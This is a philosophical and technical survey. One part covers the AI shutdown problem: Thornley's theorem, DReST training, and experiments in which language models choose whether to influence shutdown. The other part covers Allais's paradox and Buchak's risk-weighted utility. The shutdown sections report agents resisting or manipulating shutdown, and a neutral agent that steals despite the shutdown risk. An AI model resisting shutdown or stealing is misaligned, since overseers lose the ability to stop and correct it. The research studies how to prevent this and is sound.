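Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out a theorem that Thornley proved in 2024 about agents that do care when they shut down. The agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. The theorem makes six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
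- Its preferences are transitive.
- If it finds one lottery at least as good as another, it finds a higher chance of the first at least as good as a lower chance.
- It doesn't care how a lottery divides probability between prizes that it is indifferent between.
- It is a sophisticated chooser.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.

An agent will always try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects without a press, and will always try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one. Suppose the agent can cut the chance of a press from 50 to 10 per cent. Doing so and not doing so are then lotteries over the same two results, and the agent chooses the one that makes its preferred result more likely.

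So the developer wants an agent with no preference between the two results. If the agent's preferences are complete, it must then be indifferent between them, and one extra coin is enough to create a preference. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a short run with two coins and a long run with four. If the long run gains a coin, the agent prefers it and blocks the button, and if the short run gains a coin instead, the agent presses the button itself. Making the agent indifferent between all short runs and all long ones doesn't work either, because transitivity would make it indifferent between a long run with four coins and a long run with none, and it would have no reason to collect coins. A gap avoids both problems, because the agent still has no preference between the short run and the long run when one of them gains a coin, and it can still prefer more coins among runs of the same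 length.

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much from the theorem about the most dangerous situations. His dog prefers to eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when he tells it to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing would do harm. An agent that respects people's wishes would care whether it had tampered with the shutdown button after such a request, which contradicts the theorem's last assumption. Thornley intends his proposal as a safeguard for cases where training has failed to produce such an agent. Thorstad answers that an agent that sometimes ignores people's wishes may still care enough about them to avoid causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

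### From random choice to leaving the button alone

An agent that picks between short and long runs at random might seem likely to resist shutdown half the time. Thornley replies that agents in the real world never choose between a run that is certainly short and one that is certainly long. Whatever they do, there is some chance of early shutdown and some chance of late shutdown. He gives the example of an agent that wants paperclips and has to spend one to resist:

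| Action | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Chance of early shutdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 90% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 10% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its average number of paperclips will resist shutdown. But however long the run lasts, the agent makes one more paperclip if it allows shutdown. An agent that meets the condition Thornley calls Neutrality won't sacrifice anything to make one run length more likely than another, so it allows shutdown every time.

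To derive it, he assumes that a competent agent won't give something up to shift probability between things it has no preference between. If an ice-cream shop picks your flavour by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference between the flavours, you won't bribe the owner to bias the wheel. But some agents with gaps might make such a trade. Suppose Kay faces a coin flip between seven days at the beach and the painting course, and can give up the seventh day to raise the chance of the beach to 90 per cent. Her average values would go from 5 and 5.5 to 8.1 and 1, so she doesn't prefer to refuse. Having a gap is therefore not enough to guarantee that an agent satisfies the assumption. Thornley expects training to produce agents that do, since users will penalise an agent that spends their money on making one of two identical cups of coffee more likely.

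Under some further assumptions, including that the agent follows expected utility within each length, he proves that it ranks lotteries by adding up their expected utilities at each length, without weighting them by how likely each length is. The agent therefore has a complete ranking of the options it will meet after training. Its preferences are incomplete only over choices between runs of known length, which it meets in training.

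The ranking breaks independence, however. Suppose that allowing shutdown gives an 80 per cent chance of a short run with one coin and a 20 per cent chance of a long run with six. Resisting gives a 20 per cent chance of a short run with one coin and an 80 per cent chance of a long run with five. The agent allows shutdown, because it does equally well in short runs and better in long ones. Now suppose a coin toss comes first. Heads gives a long run with one coin, and tails gives the choice above. If the agent plans to allow shutdown on tails, its long runs will contain about 1.8 coins on average. If it plans to resist, they will contain about 2.8, because five-coin runs make up a larger share of its long runs than six-coin runs do under the other plan. The agent therefore prefers the plan to resist before the toss, but prefers to allow shutdown once the toss lands tails.

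Such an agent might build a robot before the toss to resist on its behalf. Thornley thinks this is unlikely to cause much trouble, because building the robot uses up resources and the agent won't use more to hide it, so people will probably notice. But an agent that keeps to its plans may not need a robot. Thornley relies on resolute choice to protect agents with gaps in their preferences from money pumps, and a fully resolute agent that planned to resist on tails would resist when the coin landed tails. His earlier rule about options already turned down doesn't require the agent to carry out that plan. The proposal therefore seems to need agents that follow the rule without keeping to all their plans.

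### A reward for varying the length

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, train agents with a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent goes through the same small world many times in a row. On run i, a coin of value c earns it

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the length it has chosen this time, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a run of that length. Dividing by m means that an agent earns as much for collecting both coins in a two-coin short run as for collecting all four in a four-coin long run. The other factor shrinks each time the agent repeats a length.

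Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects everything it can. Over four runs it earns:

| Choice of length | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long every time | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 3.70 |
| Long, short, long, short | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 4.11 |
| A fair coin flip each time (average) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.01 |

Strict alternation would earn the most reward, but the agent can't do it because it has no memory of earlier runs and can't tell one run from another. It therefore does best by randomising. Thornley and colleagues prove that, in any series of more than one run, a policy that maximises this reward scores as high as possible on both neutrality and usefulness.

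*Neutrality* is the Shannon entropy of the agent's choice of length,

−Σ P(l) log₂ P(l),

where P(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always picks the same one, 0.72 if it splits its choices 80 to 20, and 1 if it splits them evenly. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen:

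Σ P(l) × (average coins collected in runs of length l) / (the most it could collect on average in runs of length l).

An agent that takes both available coins in half its runs and all four available coins in the other half has a usefulness of 1.

### What the agents learned

In the first study, Thornley and colleagues trained simple DReST agents in nine small grids with walls, coins and a button that delayed shutdown. In one grid, the agent had four steps by default and eight if it reached the button. The researchers compared the DReST agents, which stored a separate set of action probabilities for every situation, with default agents, which earned the plain value of each coin. The DReST agents learned to be both useful and neutral, and didn't need many more runs than the default agents to learn to collect coins effectively.

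Since each of these agents learned only one grid, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether the behaviour carries over to unfamiliar ones. They trained neural networks on 976 grids, using two standard reinforcement-learning methods called PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 others. The scores are averages over five training runs of 100 million steps each:

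| Agent | Usefulness in training grids | Usefulness in new grids | Neutrality in new grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, default | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, default | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.769 |

Cullen and colleagues report that in new grids, DReST agents were more useful than default agents by 11 per cent with PPO and 18 per cent with A2C (the rounded scores give 17). They had not expected any gain, and suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely. The way usefulness is measured may also have contributed, because a DReST agent gets part of its score from short runs, where the best coin may be easier to reach, while a default agent that always presses the delay button gets its whole score from long runs.

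Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of such worlds. Each world had a smaller coin within reach and a larger one the model could reach only by pressing the button. In 1,000 test prompts, a default version of the model pressed the button and took the larger coin every time. The DReST version did so 436 times and took the smaller coin without pressing the button the other 564 times.

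### Whether this is a gap

An agent that chooses randomly between two options could be indifferent between them or have a preferential gap. Thornley accepts that telling these apart requires the small-improvement test. The neutrality scores in both studies can't distinguish them, because they measure only how evenly an agent divides its choices.

The language-model prompts come close to such a test, though, because the larger coin was worth anywhere from 1 to 25 more than the smaller one, depending on the prompt. An agent that was indifferent when the difference was 1 should always have taken the long run when it was 20. Yet the model's neutrality averaged 0.966, so it can't have made a firm choice of length in more than about 3 per cent of the prompts. It was also sensitive to the size of the coins, since it always took the larger one after pressing the button. This points to a gap, although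 a direct test would keep one pair of runs fixed, add a coin to one of them and ask again.

The model could still be called indifferent if each run is valued, as in the reward function, as a share of the most it could have collected in a run of that length. An extra coin on the long run then raises both the amount collected and the maximum, so the share stays at 100 per cent. But a run's value then depends on what else was on offer, so no utility function over the runs themselves could represent these values.

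Random error is a poor explanation for the model's choices. If the model valued only coins and sometimes made mistakes, it would lose as much by taking the smaller coin after pressing the button as by taking it without pressing. It took the smaller coin 564 times without pressing the button and never after pressing it.

A mixture of preference orderings, some favouring long runs and some short ones, is harder to rule out. As with Kay, the test is whether the model would give up anything to get the length it picks, which an agent that satisfies Neutrality never does.

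### Whether the agents pay to keep running

Cullen and colleagues tested this with 100 prompts in which the model could influence the person who would decide when to shut it down. In one prompt, leaving the person alone gave a 90 per cent chance of early shutdown with 21 coins and a 10 per cent chance of late shutdown with 46. Influencing the person cut the chance of early shutdown to 25 per cent, but also cut the coins to 8 for early shutdown and 30 for late. Influence therefore raises the average from 23.5 to 24.5 coins, even though the model gets fewer coins whether shutdown is early or late. The default model chose influence 91 per cent of the time and the DReST model 47 per cent. A model that had only learned to answer two-option questions at random would score about the same as the DReST model.

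In a revised version of the study, the team fine-tuned two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts from 40 kinds of task. They tested the models on 500 prompts in which influencing shutdown raised the average score but lowered the score at each length. The baseline was the same models before fine-tuning.

| Model | Mean probability of influencing shutdown, before and after | Prompts where influence was the likeliest answer, before and after |
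|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 to 0.30 | 59% to 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.42 to 0.23 | 53% to 0% |

Extra randomness can't explain this, because it would have pulled both models towards 0.5. Qwen went past 0.5, and Llama started below it and moved further away. The models had trained only on choices between runs of known length, so they also applied what they learned to a new kind of choice, as Thornley predicted.

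Neutrality requires that a model never accept a lower score to delay shutdown, but these models would still do so in roughly a quarter of their choices. Either a mixture of orderings or imperfect learning could explain this. In a separate set of prompts, influencing shutdown improved the score at every length, so a neutral agent should have chosen it. Qwen favoured it, but Llama was reluctant, which suggests that part of Llama's improvement came from a general aversion to influencing shutdown rather than from a gap.

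None of these agents could have resisted shutdown outside a toy problem, and it is not yet known whether the same training would work on an agent that could.

### What the method costs

Thorstad objects that the method sacrifices too much performance and that the usefulness measure doesn't reflect the loss. He would measure performance by the expected number of coins, regardless of run length. Suppose an agent can collect two coins in a short run and four in a long one. An ordinary agent presses the delay button and collects four. A fully neutral agent collects three on average, yet both have a usefulness of 1. If 100 coins were available in the long run, the neutral agent would collect 51 on average. The loss in coins has no upper limit, although with two possible run lengths it can't exceed half of what the ordinary agent collects.

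He compares the neutral agent to a man who decides not to pay his taxes because he'll be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail. The man forgets that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had anticipated this kind of objection, using an example from the philosopher James Joyce in which someone asks for $10 to protect your car. You should pay, because you would rather lose $10 and keep your windscreen than save $10 and find it smashed. A neutral agent has no such preference for the long run, so its reasoning isn't mistaken given its own preferences. But this doesn't answer the complaint about cost, because the agent's user may well prefer the long run.

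Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They avoid that measure because an agent could do well on it only by preferring longer runs, which is what they want to prevent. Thornley also gives a partial answer, which is that the trained agent ranks lotteries rather than choosing randomly between run lengths, so it can still invest for the future. In one of his examples, the agent can earn its user $1 now, or $3 a step later if it is still running. Investing loses $1 if shutdown comes early and gains $2 if it comes late. The agent gives the two lengths equal weight, so it invests.

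That weighting also makes the agent reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, the agent can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn a further $100 if it is still running at the next step. Stealing raises the chance of immediate shutdown from 1 to 99 per cent. The agent steals because stealing earns it $1 more whether the run is short or long. Its user gets $3 on average, instead of the $100 that working would bring. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing, which they couldn't do with an agent that resisted. Retraining would stop the thefts, but the agent would still ignore the risk of shutdown in its other choices. Nobody has yet measured how much harm this does in practice, and Cullen and colleagues leave that to future experiments.

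## An agent that gives certainty extra weight

The neutral agents break independence because of how they treat the length of a run. People often break it for a simpler reason, which is that they will give up a good deal to be certain of a prize. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices that bring this out. Suppose someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets, and the options pay as follows:

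| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain. They also prefer D to C, because they will probably win nothing either way, and $5 million is a lot more than $1 million. But A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, C pays the same as A, and D pays the same as B. Under independence, anyone who prefers A to B must therefore prefer C to D.

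No utility function fits the common pattern. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Someone who prefers A to B must have

u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1),

and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides gives

0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5).

Someone who prefers D to C must have

0.90u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.89u(0) + 0.11u(1),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives

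0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1),

which contradicts the earlier result. The contradiction doesn't depend on how much the person values the extra $4 million. Expected utility theory accounts for ordinary caution by making each further dollar worth less than the last, and that can't help here.

A review of the philosopher Lara Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists three possible responses to such choices. One can reject expected utility theory, call the choices irrational, or describe the outcomes differently so that the theory allows them. Buchak rejects the theory.

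### A rule that produces the pattern

One way to calculate an expected utility is to start with the worst outcome, which the agent is sure to do at least as well as, and then add each possible improvement multiplied by the chance of getting it. Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* changes the chances before multiplying. If x₁ to xₙ are the outcomes from worst to best, and pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better, the value of a lottery is

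u(x₁) + r(p₂)(u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + … + r(pₙ)(u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)).

The risk function r turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p for every probability p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) < p for every p strictly between 0 and 1, the agent weights possible improvements by less than their probability and so gives extra weight to the worse outcomes. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, points out that an outcome's weight then depends on the chance of getting something strictly better as well as on its own probability.

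Suppose that r(p) = p², and that nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. The four options are then worth:

| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| D | 0.10² × 2 | 0.0200 |

The agent prefers A to B and D to C, as Allais's subjects do. It uses the same rule and utilities for both choices, so its preferences break the axioms but are consistent.

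Raising the chance of at least $1 million from 99 to 100 per cent adds 0.0199 to a lottery's value, while raising it from 10 to 11 per cent adds only 0.0021. Going from 98 to 99 per cent adds almost as much as going from 99 to 100, so certainty gets no special bonus. With this risk function, the agent makes Allais's choices whenever $5 million is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much to it as $1 million. With r(p) = p, both limits become 1.1, so no value lies between them. But squaring the probabilities makes the agent very cautious. Even if every dollar is worth the same to it, it won't risk losing $100 on a coin flip unless it could win more than $300.

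Buchak (2017) says in *Replies to Commentators* that the rule captures the reasoning people give for their choices. A has a much higher minimum than B, which outweighs everything else, whereas C and D have the same minimum, so you might as well try for the bigger prize. James Joyce, who defends expected utility, suggests instead that once someone offers you a sure million, you may start to think of it as yours, so winning nothing feels like a loss. In that case the choices come from a reference point that changes between the two questions, and the person is inconsistent in the same way as people whose choices depend on how a question is worded.

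Both explanations probably apply to some people. Buchak cites a study by Adam Oliver in which 14 of 38 people made Allais's choices about health treatments. Of the seven who explained both choices, two gave reasons like Buchak's, two gave reasons like Joyce's, and three gave a mixture. This sample is far too small to show which explanation is more common, but it shows that one can't tell which kind of agent someone is from these choices alone.

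Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg object that $1 million is never a sure thing, because a rich person's life can still go well or badly. Buchak agrees that her rule applies to final outcomes and that money is only a means to them. Thoma and Weisberg replaced each prize with a bell curve of how well life might go. If the curves had a standard deviation of 0.2 or more, no risk function of the form r(p) = pˣ produced Allais's choices. At 0.1, exponents between 2.05 and 2.9 did, but a spread that narrow means the agent is nearly certain that life with the million would be better than life without it.

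Buchak answers that $1 million mostly protects people against the worst lives, so the curves should be lopsided. With lopsided curves and a lower utility for $5 million, she reproduces the choices at spreads of up to 0.17. She also says that people who consider Allais's question treat the prizes as final, which is a natural way to read the question. This defends the reasoning but doesn't show how often it applies to decisions outside a thought experiment.

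### The same choice in two steps

Now suppose that the agent learns whether it has drawn one of tickets 12 to 100 before it has to choose:

```
Before the draw
 ├─ 89%: tickets 12–100 ──> $1 million
 └─ 11%: tickets 1–11
      ├─ plays safe ──────> $1 million
      └─ gambles ─────────> 10/11 chance of $5 million,
                            1/11 chance of nothing
```

A plan to play safe gives the agent the same chances as A, and a plan to gamble gives it the same chances as B. The agent therefore plans to play safe before the draw, since A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.9901. But if it draws one of tickets 1 to 11, the sure million is worth 1 and the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. The agent now prefers to gamble, although neither its utilities nor its risk function has changed.

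| Chooser | With tickets 1–11 | Value before the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | plans to play safe, then gambles | 0.9901 |
| Sophisticated, with no way to bind itself | gambles, as it foresaw | 0.9901 |
| Sophisticated, able to rule out the gamble for a fee of 0.005 | plays safe | 0.9950 |
| Resolute | plays safe, as planned | 1 |

The sophisticated chooser would give up as much as 0.0099 units of utility to rule out the gamble. That is about $9,900 if its utility rises evenly over the first million dollars.

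It would pay the same amount to avoid information. Suppose it has to choose between A and B, and someone offers to tell it first whether its ticket is numbered 12 to 100. The choice makes no difference if it is, and the agent will choose B if it isn't. So if the agent listens, it faces the same chances as if it had chosen B, whereas it can get a sure million by choosing A without listening. An expected-utility maximiser would never pay to avoid free information that affects only its own choice, because it could always ignore the information.

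A dealer can exploit both the naive and the sophisticated agent. Suppose the naive agent has signed up for the gamble. Before the draw, it pays a small fee to switch to the safe plan. If it then draws one of tickets 1 to 11, it pays another fee to switch back and ends up with the gamble it started with. If it draws any other ticket, it has paid one fee for a switch that made no difference.

In Gustafsson's money pump against agents that break independence, the sophisticated agent starts with the safe plan and knows that the dealer will offer it the gamble if it draws one of tickets 1 to 11. It foresees that it would accept, so it pays the dealer in advance to go away, as the coffee drinker did. It ends up with a million minus the fee whichever ticket comes up, although it could have kept the whole million by refusing both offers.

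Not everyone who makes Allais's choices would prefer the gamble to the sure million after the draw. But someone who prefers the million at that point will have trouble with the second pair instead. If tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing, she will plan to gamble, because she prefers D to C, and then take the million when she draws one of tickets 1 to 11. Gustafsson therefore gives another money pump that works against both kinds of person. Suppose a coin flip will give the agent C on heads and B on tails. For a fee, the dealer will exchange C for D if the coin lands heads, or B for A if it lands tails. The agent is willing to pay in both cases. But before the flip, its overall chances are the same with the exchanges as without them:

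| | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps C on heads and B on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| Exchanges for D on heads and A on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% |

An agent that foresees this will pay a smaller fee before the flip to stop the dealer from making the offers, so it too pays for a lottery it already had.

### Whether the change of plan is a fault

Hammond's 1988 argument for independence rests on two principles. *Dynamic consistency* requires an agent to carry out the plans it makes. *Consequentialism*, here another name for decision-tree separability and not an ethical view, requires the agent's choice at each point to depend only on what can still happen. Suppose also that the agent judges a plan by the overall chances it gives of each outcome. If the agent prefers X to Y, by consequentialism it will choose X over Y wherever the choice comes up in a tree, no matter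 what it might have won on another branch. By dynamic consistency, it must have planned to do so. It must therefore prefer a p chance of X and otherwise C to a p chance of Y and otherwise C, for every C and every p above zero, as independence requires.

The essay *On The Independence Axiom* accepts this proof but points out that only dynamic consistency protects an agent from money pumps. An agent that keeps to its plans and gives up consequentialism can therefore break independence safely. The essay says sophisticated choosers are also safe, because they never make a plan they will later abandon, but Gustafsson's agent is a sophisticated chooser and still pays the dealer to go away.

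Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects consequentialism for agents like this one. An agent that has drawn one of tickets 1 to 11 has already run a risk, and he argues that this risk can still matter to the agent after it has passed. On his view, when the agent compares the two options after the draw, it should still count the other 89 tickets as part of the lottery. The safe option is then still worth 1 and the gamble 0.9901, so the agent prefers the safe option and willingly carries out its plan.

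McClennen reaches the same result through resolute choice. His agent sticks to its plan even when another option looks better given what can still happen, as people do when they keep a promise that has become inconvenient. *On The Independence Axiom* defends this as perfectly rational, since following the plan was best when the agent made it.

Gustafsson thinks this defence fails on any interpretation. If the agent still prefers the gamble after the draw, it acts against its own preference by choosing the safe option, and the reason for making the plan no longer applies. If planning changes its preferences, it escapes the money pump only by giving up the preferences it was supposed to defend. If planning removes its ability to gamble, it has a way to bind itself that wasn't in the original decision tree, and a dealer could charge for that.

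None of these objections quite fits Machina's agent. Its preferences covered the whole lottery from the start, so it never acts against them or changes them. Gustafsson's objection to this agent has to be that the 89 tickets can no longer affect it and so shouldn't influence its choice. This has some force, because two agents with the same utilities and risk function could face the same choice between a sure million and the gamble, and one would refuse the gamble only because it had earlier had a good chance of getting the million without choosing. To act as Machina recommends, an agent has to remember the risks it has run and decide how far back to count them. An observer would also need to know about those risks to predict the agent's choices.

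Buchak makes a related point in reply to Joyce, who uses the following case against her theory. Suppose Jacob values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p². One bookmaker will sell him a bet for 10 cents that pays $1 if an event with a 30 per cent chance occurs. Another will pay him 50 cents for the same bet. The bet is worth only 9 cents to Jacob, and he would need at least 51 cents to take on the obligation to pay out. If he considers each offer separately, he refuses both and loses a certain profit of 40 cents. Buchak replies that Jacob should consider the two offers together, and he will then accept both. He may miss the profit if he doesn't know about the second offer, but he never knowingly turns it down.

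That works for Jacob because his best plan remains attractive at each step. After he buys the bet, selling it for 50 cents removes all his risk. The agent in Allais's tree knows everything that is coming and still wants to abandon its best plan. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak maintains that agents who follow her rule can defend their behaviour over time as either sophisticated or resolute choosers. Rachael Briggs, a philosopher who favours expected utility, disputes that they can defend it as sophisticated choosers. The tree supports Briggs, at least if a defence has to explain why the agent pays for something it could have kept for free.

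Briggs also objects that the agent loses a useful way of simplifying decisions. An expected-utility maximiser can work out a gamble's value once and use that number wherever the gamble appears, but Buchak's agent can't. By itself, the gamble in the tree is worth about 1.65. If the agent treated it as a sure prize of that value, the whole plan would offer an 11 per cent chance of the prize and an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, and would seem to be worth 1 + 0.11² × 0.65, or about 1.008. The agent would then plan to gamble, though that plan is actually worth 0.9901. Buchak accepts that agents who follow her rule need to know more before they can decide, but she thinks a gamble's value should depend on its context.

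### Regret as part of the outcome

The third response to Allais keeps expected utility and redescribes the outcomes. Someone who chooses B and draws ticket 1 gets nothing when she could have had a million for certain. Someone who chooses D and draws ticket 1 also gets nothing, but she was never offered a sure million. If an agent would feel regret only in the first case, these are different outcomes and may have different utilities.

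Suppose that nothing without regret is still worth 0, and nothing with regret is worth −d. With utilities of 1 and 2 for the other prizes, A is better than B if

1 > 0.10 × 2 + 0.89 × 1 − 0.01d,

which means that d must be greater than 9. The regret would have to be more than nine times as bad as winning a million is good. But if $5 million is worth only 1.2 times as much as $1 million, any d above 1 is enough, so the explanation isn't absurd for someone who has little use for the extra $4 million.

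The regret explanation and Buchak's predict different choices when the agent is offered either $1 million or a 10/11 chance of $5 million, with no earlier draw. The regretful agent takes the million, because the gamble is worth 20/11 − d/11 to it, which is less than 1 when d is more than 9. Buchak's agent, with the same utilities for the prizes, takes the gamble. Another test would be to promise the winnings to a charity and never tell anyone which ticket came up or what the other option would have paid. People who expected to feel regret would then have less reason to choose A, but people who give extra weight to the worst outcomes would still choose it.

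A willingness to pay for restrictions doesn't prove that an agent breaks independence, because a regretful agent can satisfy all four axioms and still pay to bind itself. Suppose tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing and the agent can wait for the draw before choosing. If it draws one of tickets 1 to 11, it will take the million to avoid the risk of regret, so waiting is worth 0.11. Committing to the gamble before the draw is worth 0.20, because the agent then never turns down a sure million. It will therefore pay up to 0.09 to commit, much as Gul and Pesendorfer's tempted consumer pays to keep money out of reach.

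Real regret may belong in the description of an outcome, but redescribing outcomes can make any preferences fit expected utility theory. Buchak argues that this creates a dilemma. If we can divide outcomes as finely as we like and assign them whatever utilities we need, then many utility functions and any probabilities will fit the agent, so calling it an expected-utility maximiser is uninformative. If we restrict the descriptions enough to prevent this, she claims, we can no longer assign the outcomes consistent utilities.

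Richard Pettigrew found a way around the second half of the dilemma. He treats a prize won in one lottery as a different outcome from the same prize won in another. He then divides the amount that each prize contributes to the lottery's risk-weighted value by the prize's probability, and uses the result as its new utility. (Prizes with equal utilities count together.) The expected value of these new utilities is always the same as Buchak's value. She accepts that the method is consistent, but objects that the new utilities don't measure anything recognisable. The prizes in B show why:

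| Prize in B | Original utility | New utility | New utility if the originals are 10, 11 and 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 19.90 |
| $1 million | 1 | 1.09 | 11.99 |
| $5 million | 2 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

In the third column, winning $5 million is worse than winning $1 million. The last column starts from utilities that are all 10 higher. These represent the same preferences, but winning nothing is now the best outcome. Buchak concludes that Pettigrew has combined two separate attitudes, how much the agent wants each prize and how it feels about risk, into a single number that measures neither.

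Gustafsson allows only distinctions that it is rational to care about. He says it makes no sense to care, for its own sake, about a chance that has already gone, because that is like caring about money already spent. He acknowledges that this limit goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice, which doesn't restrict what an agent may want. The limit would rule out descriptions invented only to save the axiom. But it seems too strict if it also rules out regret, since regret affects how a person's life goes even if she would be better off without it.

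### When a coin flip beats both of its outcomes

Buchak's agent never values a lottery more highly than the best prize in it. *Geometric rationality*, a proposal by the researcher Scott Garrabrant, breaks independence in a way that allows this. It applies to an agent with several utility functions, which may belong to the members of a group or to the different concerns of one person. To evaluate a lottery, the agent works out the expected utility according to each function and multiplies the results:

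E(u₁, L)^w₁ × E(u₂, L)^w₂ × … × E(uₙ, L)^wₙ.

The utilities can't be negative, and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1. If there is only one utility function, the rule is ordinary expected utility.

Garrabrant's example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob may also get a job in California, which he would like best of all and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. Suppose that Alice gives Atlanta, Boston and California utilities of 6, 2 and 2, that Bob gives them 1, 5 and 10, and that the two have equal weight. Multiplying their average utilities then ranks the options in the same order as the formula:

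| Option | Alice's average | Bob's average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Boston | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| A coin flip between Atlanta and Boston | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 80% chance of California, otherwise Atlanta | 2.8 | 8.2 | 22.96 |
| 80% chance of California, otherwise Boston | 2 | 9 | 18 |

The couple strictly prefers the coin flip to either city, and would do better still with a three-in-eight chance of Atlanta, which scores 12.25. An expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a lottery to every one of its outcomes, because an average can't be higher than the highest number in it. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* explains that the extra value arises because multiplying two averages also multiplies one person's utility for one outcome by the other person's utility for another. Most of the coin flip's score comes from multiplying Alice's 6 for Atlanta by Bob's 5 for Boston,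 even though they can't live in both cities.

The last two rows show another violation of independence. The couple prefers Boston to Atlanta when those are the only options, but prefers Atlanta as the alternative to California. Garrabrant argues that Bob already does very well in the 80 per cent of cases where he gets the job, so it is fair for Alice to get her choice in the other 20 per cent.

If the job falls through, the couple could be tempted to pay to switch to Boston. Garrabrant says they will refuse, because they still count the cases in which Bob would have gone to California. This is Machina's answer again, and it asks a lot of Bob, who has lost the job and now has to live in the city he likes least because of what might have happened. A resolute couple flips the coin once and moves, but a couple that follows its present preferences would not accept the result. If the coin lands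 on Boston, they have an option worth 10, while another flip is worth 12, so they will pay to flip again and keep paying for as long as someone offers.

One could instead add up Alice's and Bob's utilities. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the group and each member satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. With equal weights, Atlanta, Boston and the coin flip all come to 7, so the couple has no reason to prefer the flip. A group that wants to share chances fairly therefore has to break one of Harsanyi's conditions or describe the outcomes more finely. For example, it could treat "Atlanta after Bob got an offer" and "Atlanta after he didn't" as different outcomes, although that brings back the worry that redescribing outcomes can make any preference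 fit the axioms. The couple also needs the coin flip only if they can't compensate each other. Garrabrant agrees that they should maximise a sum if Bob could compensate Alice at a fixed rate.

A group may want to randomise without becoming an agent that permanently breaks the axioms. Suppose two AI systems are considering a merger. One wants to turn most of the available matter into paperclips, and the other wants to turn it into staples. If they build a successor that maximises the sum of their utilities, it will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed and ignore the other, so the system with the less promising goal has reason to refuse. Both might instead agree to toss a coin they trust and build a successor with the winner's goal. That successor would be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, and only the agreement to toss the coin would reflect a preference for randomising.

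### Unknown probabilities

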